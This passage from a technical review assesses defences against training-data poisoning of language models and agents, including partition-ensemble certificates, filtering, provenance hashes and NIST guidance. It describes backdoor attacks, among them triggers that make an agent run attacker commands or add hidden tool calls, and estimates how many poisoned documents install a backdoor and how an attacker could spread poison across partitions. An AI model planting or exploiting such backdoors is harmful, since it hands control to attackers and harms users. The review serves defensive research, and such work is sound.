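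They also calculated how many of 100 prompts an attacker could corrupt at once, since an attacker may have to keep up a false answer over several turns of a conversation. At nine changes, this raised the share of prompts protected at the first harmful token from 26–55% to 93–99%. These figures need checking, because the equivalent calculation for stability added less than 10 points. Also, under the published formula, the attacker can change only models that already vote for the harmful token, while the proof describes the opposite. The formula may contain a misprint, but the single-prompt results are a safer guide.

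### Poison in the shared base model

All these certificates cover only the data used after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, so they give no protection if the shared pretrained model already contains a backdoor.

Clean training afterwards may not remove the backdoor. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained agents from scratch on web text containing 0.1% poison meant to make them run an attacker's command when a trigger appeared. They then trained the models on clean data in three further stages. In the largest model (4 billion parameters), the more effective of two triggers worked at least once in 32 attempts on 92.0% of prompts after the first clean stage and 92.7% after the last. It worked in about half of individual attempts.

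### What 250 poisoned documents demand

To cover pretraining, a developer would have to split the pretraining text itself. Suppose the attacker has planted 250 documents, the number that was enough in the main experiment by Souly and colleagues. A certificate against that many requires a margin of 501 votes, or 500 if the winner also wins ties, so at least that many models would have to agree on every token.

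Splitting the largest model's 260 billion training tokens 501 ways would leave about 520 million per model. At the researchers' ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, each part would suit a model with only 26 million parameters instead of 13 billion. An ensemble of models that small could not replace the original.

A much smaller ensemble might still stop the attack. If the developer split the text into five parts at random, each would contain about 50 poisoned documents, and 100 had been too few to plant the backdoor at any model size. Each part would have 52 billion tokens, within the range Souly and colleagues tested. All five models would probably be free of the backdoor.

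This is an inference from experiments on single models, not a guarantee. Five models can certify an answer against at most two changes. The attacker may also know how the developer splits the data and could put 125 documents into each of two parts. The researchers tested 100 and 250 documents but nothing in between, so their experiments don't show whether 125 would be enough.

Two corrupted models out of five would lose a vote between two labels, but they might win a vote on the next word. If the three clean models each chose a different harmless word, the attacker's word would win with two votes. This is less likely with a backdoor that produces gibberish, because two models writing random tokens would seldom agree.

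### Whether the number or the share of poisoned examples matters

Random splitting lowers the number of poisoned examples per model but not their share of its training data, so the argument for a five-model ensemble holds only if the number matters more than the share.

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately across 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters. The backdoor made an agent add a hidden tool call after a certain date, and they counted it as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time. It was never installed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up nearly half the data, but became common from about 1,000. The installation rate showed no steady trend with the share of poisoned examples.

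These results suggest that splitting can help even when a dataset contains many poisoned examples. Suppose it has 2,800 poisoned examples and 3,180 clean ones. A model trained on all of it would probably learn the backdoor, but if the developer split the data among four models, each would have only about 700 poisoned examples. Near the threshold, the result depended heavily on chance. Four runs with the same data and different random seeds had success rates from 23% to 99.7%, although their training losses were almost identical. Some members of an ensemble might therefore learn a backdoor that others missed.

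The number of poisoned documents needed also depends on the planted behaviour. Hu and colleagues tried 250 poisoned documents with models of three sizes, and the backdoor never worked. With 50,000 documents and the weaker trigger, the share of prompts on which it worked at least once in 32 attempts was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the models trained on different amounts of text, so these results cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the training data.

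Model size may also matter. When Hu and colleagues trained all three models on the same text, 0.1% of it poisoned, the stronger trigger succeeded on 13% of prompts for the smallest model and 93% for the largest. An ensemble of smaller models might resist this attack better for that reason alone, although smaller models are less capable.

Some attacks, such as Phantom Transfer, depend more on the share, and random splitting would probably achieve little against them.

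### A test with 10% poison

Ghitu and Wicker also attacked their 20-model ensembles with far more poison than any certificate could cover. They altered about 10% of the preference data so that the chatbot would bring up a chosen subject whenever a prompt ended with a particular ordinary question. They altered examples throughout the dataset, so about 10% of each model's part was also poisoned. They measured the attack's success by how much more often the subject appeared than it did with a model trained on clean data.

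| Model and subject | Attack success, one model | Attack success, 20 models |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B, Trump | 35.7% | 1.49% |
| OLMo-1B, Tesla | 34.2% | 2.75% |
| Gemma2-2B, Tesla | 10.9% | 0.52% |
| Qwen1.5-4B, Immigration | 33.6% | 3.72% |

The ensemble did better than the single model in all 24 comparisons, which covered three kinds of model, four subjects and two settings for the randomness of the output. The highest attack success rate against any ensemble was 5.73%, compared with 48.9% for the corresponding single model.

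The researchers trained the single model for 5,000 steps and each member of the ensemble for only 250, to keep the total amount of training equal. This reduced both the number of poisoned examples and the length of training for each member, so the result does not clearly show that splitting works even when the share of poison stays the same.

The shorter training could explain much of the result. Souly and colleagues found that an attack needed more poisoned examples in total when each training batch contained more of them. They suspect that an attack succeeds only after the model has taken a certain number of training steps that include poisoned examples. In the 10% test, nearly every step included some, so each ensemble member had about 250 such steps and the single model about 5,000. The attack might work again if a developer trained each member for longer.

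The vote itself probably helped too, because a model can mention Tesla at almost any point in an answer, and 20 models that all tend to do so may not do it at the same token. A backdoor that always produces the same opening words would be harder to outvote. To find out how much each factor contributes, researchers would have to train single models on one part for different lengths of time and measure the attack before and after voting.

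### Splitting the data by source

If an attack's success depends on the share of training data that is poisoned, splitting the data by supplier may be better than splitting it at random. A supplier whose data is entirely poisoned can then corrupt one model completely, but the others are trained on none of that data.

Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) use this approach for fine-tuning in *Defense via Consensus*. They train one "teacher" model on each source, have the teachers jointly rewrite the training answers, and train a single "student" on the results. In the simplest version, the score for each possible next token is the lowest probability that any teacher gives it. Suppose one teacher gives "Eagle" a probability of 0.9 and "The" 0.1, while the other gives "The" 0.6 and "A" 0.4. Only "The" gets any probability from both teachers, so it begins the student's training answer.

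In one experiment, both teachers had learned to end answers with a joke, and each had learned its own unwanted opening word. The student kept the joke in 94% of answers and never used either opening word. In another, the teachers passed on a hidden preference for pandas or eagles through subliminal learning. A version of the method that compares each teacher with the original model almost eliminated this preference, leaving it about half a percentage point above the original model's, and kept 86% of the jokes.

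The student also avoids the ensemble's slow answers, since only one model has to run after training. But the method gives no certificate. In principle, a developer could prove that poison had not affected the student by certifying every word of every rewritten answer, provided the prompts came from a trusted source. The stability results of Ghitu and Wicker cover about eight tokens, far fewer than this would require.

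The method also assumes that more sources teach the useful behaviour than teach any one harmful behaviour. An attacker who poses as several suppliers could break that assumption. Narang and colleagues have not tested the method against sources that adapt to it, and their training experiments cover only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers.

### Whether pretraining could be split

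None of these language-model experiments split the pretraining text, though a small ensemble need not take more computation than a single large model. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so training five 2.6-billion-parameter models on 52 billion tokens each would take about a fifth of the computation of training one 13-billion-parameter model on all 260 billion. Running all five would take about as much computation as running the large model.

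The ensemble would be less capable than a single model, because each of its models would be much smaller and trained on only a fifth of the text. On ImageNet, voting recovered little of the accuracy that the individual models lost. A developer could keep all five models at 13 billion parameters, and training them would take about as much computation as training one on all the text. But answering would then take five times the computation, and each model would still be trained on only a fifth of the text.

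A direct test would train five models on separate fifths of a poisoned dataset and count how many learn the backdoor. It would also have to measure how good their combined answers are compared with those of one model trained on the whole dataset, because a developer is unlikely to accept a much weaker chatbot for protection against an attack that may never happen.

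## Using the two defences together, and what NIST advises

A developer who trains a partition ensemble may also want to filter the data so that fewer poisoned examples reach the models. The ensemble's certificate counts changes to the filtered data the models train on, but an attacker changes the collected data before it is filtered. The certificate still holds after filtering as long as one change to the collected data affects only one model.

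### Filters that preserve the certificate

A filter preserves the certificate if it applies a fixed rule to each example separately. It might drop every text shorter than 20 words, or every text that a model trained on trusted data scores as too unpredictable. An example added by the attacker then doesn't change which other examples the filter keeps, and is itself either dropped or sent to one part.

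Suppose the vote after filtering certifies an answer against 11 changes. If an attacker inserts 100 examples and the filter removes 90, only 10 reach the models and the answer stays the same. The developer still cannot claim a certificate against 100 insertions, because a different attack might get all 100 past the filter. Filtering makes real attacks harder but does not raise the number of changes the certificate covers, and can lower it by removing so much clean data that the models agree less often.

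An AI judge counts as a fixed rule if it reads one example at a time and always gives the same result for the same example. The word-frequency filter that Draganov and colleagues tested is not a fixed rule, because it compares word frequencies in the suspect dataset with those in a reference dataset. A single long example that repeated an ordinary word could so change the filter's decisions about clean examples in every part.

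The developer can also split the data first and run a separate filter inside each part. The filter then becomes the first step in training that part's model, and it can use anything computed from that part alone, such as averages or clusters. But each filter has much less data. Splitting CIFAR-10 into 50 parts leaves about 100 images of each class per part, compared with 5,000 in the SPECTRE tests. If an attacker spread 125 poisoned images evenly, each part would contain two or three, probably too few to form a clear cluster.

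### How one example can mislead a whole-dataset filter

For example, a developer might train an ensemble of three models on nine examples with the values 1 to 9. The developer splits the examples into three parts, one for each model, according to the remainder when each value is divided by 3. Before splitting them, the developer removes every example more than 6 away from the average of the whole dataset. The average is 5, so all nine stay.

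An attacker now adds one example with the value 105. The average rises to 15, and the filter keeps only values from 9 to 21.

| Part | Training data before the attack | Training data after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 4, 7 | None |
| 2 | 2, 5, 8 | None |
| 3 | 3, 6, 9 | 9 |

The filter removed the poisoned example, but it also removed eight of the nine clean ones, and all three models changed. If the three models had agreed on an answer before the attack, the usual formula would have certified that answer against one insertion. That guarantee no longer holds, even though the attacker made only one insertion.

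Using the median instead of the average would have prevented this, since the centre would have moved only from 5 to 5.5. But clean examples close to the cut-off can still switch sides when the centre moves slightly, so the developer would need to prove how many could switch.

Some filters remove a fixed share of the data. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024) uses a version of Spectral Signatures that always removes the most suspicious 15%. The quota alone weakens a certificate only to a limited extent. If every example had a fixed score, adding or deleting one example would change at most two of the examples the filter keeps, so a certificate against 11 changes would still cover five. The scoring is a larger problem, because Spectral Signatures takes its scores from a network trained on the whole dataset, and one poisoned example could alter every score.

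Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, measured this kind of failure in differential privacy, another guarantee that depends on limiting the effect of one example. They added 256 near-copies of one CIFAR-10 image, each similar to the original but not to the other copies. A standard deduplication tool removed the copies if the original was present and kept them if it was absent, so two datasets that differed by one image before deduplication differed by 256 afterwards. The standard analysis gave a privacy loss of at most 3, but the real loss was at least 22. They found that Activation Clustering also makes the removal of one example depend on others. They still recommend deduplication, because repeated data is a worse privacy risk.

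A developer can keep a weaker certificate by limiting the knock-on effect. *Provable Privacy with Non-Private Pre-Processing* (2024) proves that adding or deleting one example changes the output of deduplication by no more than the size of the largest cluster of near-duplicates. If no cluster could exceed five examples, even after an attack, a certificate against 11 changes to the filtered data would cover two changes to the collected data. Exact copies are easier to deal with because they have the same hash and go to the same part, where the developer can remove them without weakening the certificate.

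### Experiments that combine or compare the defences

*Through the Stealth Lens* (2025) combines a filter with a certified defence to protect the documents a chatbot looks up while answering, not its training data. With both defences, attacks succeeded 1.22% of the time on average, less often than with either alone. The certified defence could still limit the combination's accuracy. The low success rate is encouraging for training data too, but a training set can contain billions of documents, far more than the few a chatbot looks up per question.

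*Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees* (2024) tests the two approaches separately on decision trees, which classify an input through a series of simple questions. One defence was a filter that compares each example with its nearest neighbours, and the other was bagging. Each recovered an average of 0.15 on the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, but the attacks still did significant damage against both. The experiment does not show whether the two gains would add up.

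Cleaning can also mean repairing examples instead of removing them. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024), in *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning*, used an off-the-shelf image generator to remove small alterations from training images. This cut the success rates of seven clean-label attacks to between 0% and 16%, with a negligible loss of accuracy. The method has its own certificate, which covers only alterations below a certain size. It could also be used to clean the data before training a partition ensemble, provided that any random noise it adds to an image depends on that image alone.

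### NIST's judgements on cleaning

Vassilev and colleagues say that sanitisation works better against a backdoor attack that "controls a relatively large fraction of training data" and less well against stealthy ones. They conclude that attackers face a trade-off between success and detectability. The image experiments mostly support this. Spectral Signatures did much worse when poison was rarer, and hiding a blended trigger from the filters made the attack less successful.

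Later work on language models qualifies this. An attacker may lose very little by using few poisoned documents, since 250 were enough in a training set of 260 billion tokens. Poisoning a large share of the data does not guarantee detection. Draganov and colleagues tested filters mainly on entirely poisoned datasets, and the filters found little, partly because there was no clean majority for comparison.

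For generative AI, Vassilev and colleagues warn that "detecting poisoned data within a large training corpus may be very difficult". When poison is rare, even an excellent filter would discard hundreds of clean documents for each poisoned one. But the difficulty depends on the attack, and ordinary quality filters can catch undisguised poison.

*SAGE* cites tests of five filters that compare suspect data with a supposedly clean sample. The filters' performance collapsed once just under 1% of that sample was poisoned. SAGE therefore uses confirmed poisoned examples as well as confirmed clean ones. Developers could get some of the poisoned examples from what Vassilev and colleagues call poison forensics, which traces an attack on a deployed model back to the training examples responsible. A filter that compared each new example only with a fixed set of confirmed examples would also preserve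 an ensemble's certificate.

Vassilev and colleagues call targeted attacks "notoriously challenging to defend against", and cite the impossibility proof by Jagielski and colleagues. That proof assumes the attacker has enough poison to match the size of the smallest group in the data. For smaller budgets, *Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning* (2021) shows that a learner can still become accurate when the attacker aims at a particular test input, provided the learner uses a partition ensemble and ignores any part that is too small. With m training examples and t parts, the minimum size is m/(6t), and with high probability at least a quarter of the parts are large enough. An attacker who corrupts b parts then controls at most 4b/t of the votes, which is 10% for 25 corrupted parts out of 1,000. NIST's description is fair for large budgets and small groups. Of the defences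 with proofs for smaller budgets, its list of mitigations for targeted attacks includes differential privacy, which may lower accuracy, but not partition ensembles.

### NIST's judgements on certified training and testing

Vassilev and colleagues call the results of certified training "encouraging". They want more research on complex models, several types of data and unusual inputs, and on ways to weaken the assumptions about the data and improve performance. They also consider very large models, including language models and image generators, a challenge.

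Researchers have since made progress on new types of data. Gosch and colleagues tested networks of connected items, including one of research papers linked by citations. When they simply divided the links among more than about 30 parts, the ensemble became less accurate than a model that ignored links. Their method generally brought accuracy back to 70–80%. If the attacker can change both labels and links, however, the data supports only about ten parts, and the ensemble can certify hardly any correct answers against even one change.

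Performance has improved most for attacks on labels. Mohgaonkar and colleagues report that an earlier exact method was practical only for a few hundred training examples, while theirs handles the 50,000 in CIFAR-10, at least for infinitely wide networks.

The caveat about very large models still applies. Ghitu and Wicker extended certificates to chatbots and agents, but only for fine-tuning data and for models with up to about four billion parameters. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* found that splitting the data greatly reduced accuracy on ImageNet.

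Vassilev and colleagues also advise researchers who propose a defence to try to break it themselves, because many defences look powerful until someone designs an attack for them. For example, the filters in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* stopped older attacks but failed against the paper's new ones. Tests should also include several attackers at once, because some defences in *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* stopped an attack on its own but missed it when other attackers had poisoned the same data.

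NIST also advises measuring accuracy, robustness and other qualities together on a Pareto plot, which shows whether one defence does better on some measure without doing worse on any other. GradSentry beat CUBE in this way, removing less clean data and leaving the model more accurate. Often, though, each option is better on some measure. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble of 250 models did better than an ensemble of 50 against larger attacks, but was less accurate when there was no attack.

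### Provenance and published hashes

Vassilev and colleagues recommend an integrity check for data from the web. The dataset's publisher computes and publishes a cryptographic hash of each file, and anyone who downloads the file computes the hash again and compares the two. Changing one character of the file gives a different hash, and unlike with the sum of pixel values that Levine and Feizi used, nobody has a feasible way to construct another file with the same hash.

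Checking each file against the publisher's list stops an attacker who buys an expired domain and replaces its content after the publisher has made the list. This check also preserves an ensemble's certificate, because the list is fixed and the result for each file doesn't depend on the other files.

A matching hash proves only that the file has not changed since the publisher computed the hash. It does not help if the page was already poisoned, if an insider altered the data beforehand, or if the attacker can also replace the published hashes. The check would not have caught the attacks on Gmail or VirusTotal, where the systems received exactly what the attackers had sent. It also rejects harmless edits, so a developer who uses an old list loses every page its owner has since updated.

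Vassilev and colleagues also recommend attestation, a verifiable record of where data came from and whether anyone has altered it. They suggest adding this after sanitisation, so that later users can confirm they have the cleaned version. Such records could help with cases like the red leads, which no filter can settle from the data alone, and could also support limits on each contributor or an ensemble with one model per source. But a known source may still be dishonest, and one attacker may operate several accounts.

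As a last line of defence, NIST advises developers to assume that some poison will get through. They should treat a generative model as an untrusted part of a larger system, and design the system so that the model's outputs can do only limited harm. For example, an agent with a backdoor is less dangerous if it cannot send money or delete files without a person's approval.

### Official guidance since 2025

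In May 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies issued an information sheet on AI data security. According to the news site ExecutiveGov, the sheet's steps against poisoning include quality controls and verifying the origin of data during collection. These steps largely match NIST's advice. Like other filters, quality controls are weak against poison that looks like good data.

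NIST's Cyber AI Profile applies its general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. Farmer (2026, *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*) reports that NIST released a preliminary draft on 16 December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. The profile covers the security of AI systems, the use of AI in cyber defence, and attacks that use AI. It helps organisations set priorities across all three areas, so it is much broader than a guide to data poisoning.

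NIST is also writing control overlays, which adapt standard security controls to particular kinds of AI system. Slides from NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop* (2026) list overlays for agents, language models, prediction and classification. A NIST manager expected to issue the profile and the draft overlay for predictive AI in summer 2026, according to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (May 2026). The overlay for agents was due by early autumn, and NIST planned to finish the guidance by 2027.

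In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that it said supports continuous monitoring and updating of AI systems. Updating can remove a known backdoor, but it also gives attackers another chance to add poison. Vassilev and colleagues point out that the attackers of Tay, Gmail and VirusTotal all relied on systems that kept learning from new data. If a developer keeps adding to one dataset, an ensemble's certificate has to cover all the poison accumulated in that dataset.

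On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft of a new edition of its catalogue of attacks, open for comment until 18 December. The draft focuses on agents. It also uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the 2025 edition used "AI". ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* attributes this wording to an executive order on the language that federal agencies use.

### How the defences compare

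| Defence | Assumption | Guarantee | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter with a fixed rule for each example | Poison breaks the rule | None alone, but preserves an ensemble's certificate | Some clean data, often including rare examples | Poison obeys the rule |
| Filter that uses the whole dataset | Poison stands out from a clean majority | Usually none, and can void an ensemble's certificate | Clean data, and often an extra training run | Poison is rare, disguised or distorts the filter's picture of normal data |
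| Partition ensemble | Each example reaches one model, and each model learns enough from its part | An answer stays the same within a stated poison budget | Lower accuracy, and several models to run | Attacker exceeds the budget or has poisoned a shared base model |
| Ensemble with a fixed-rule filter, or a filter inside each part | The ensemble's assumptions | The ensemble's certificate | The costs of both | Too much poison passes the filter |
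| Published hashes | The publisher's copy was clean | The file has not changed since the publisher hashed it | Little computing, but loses pages with harmless edits | Poison was there from the start |
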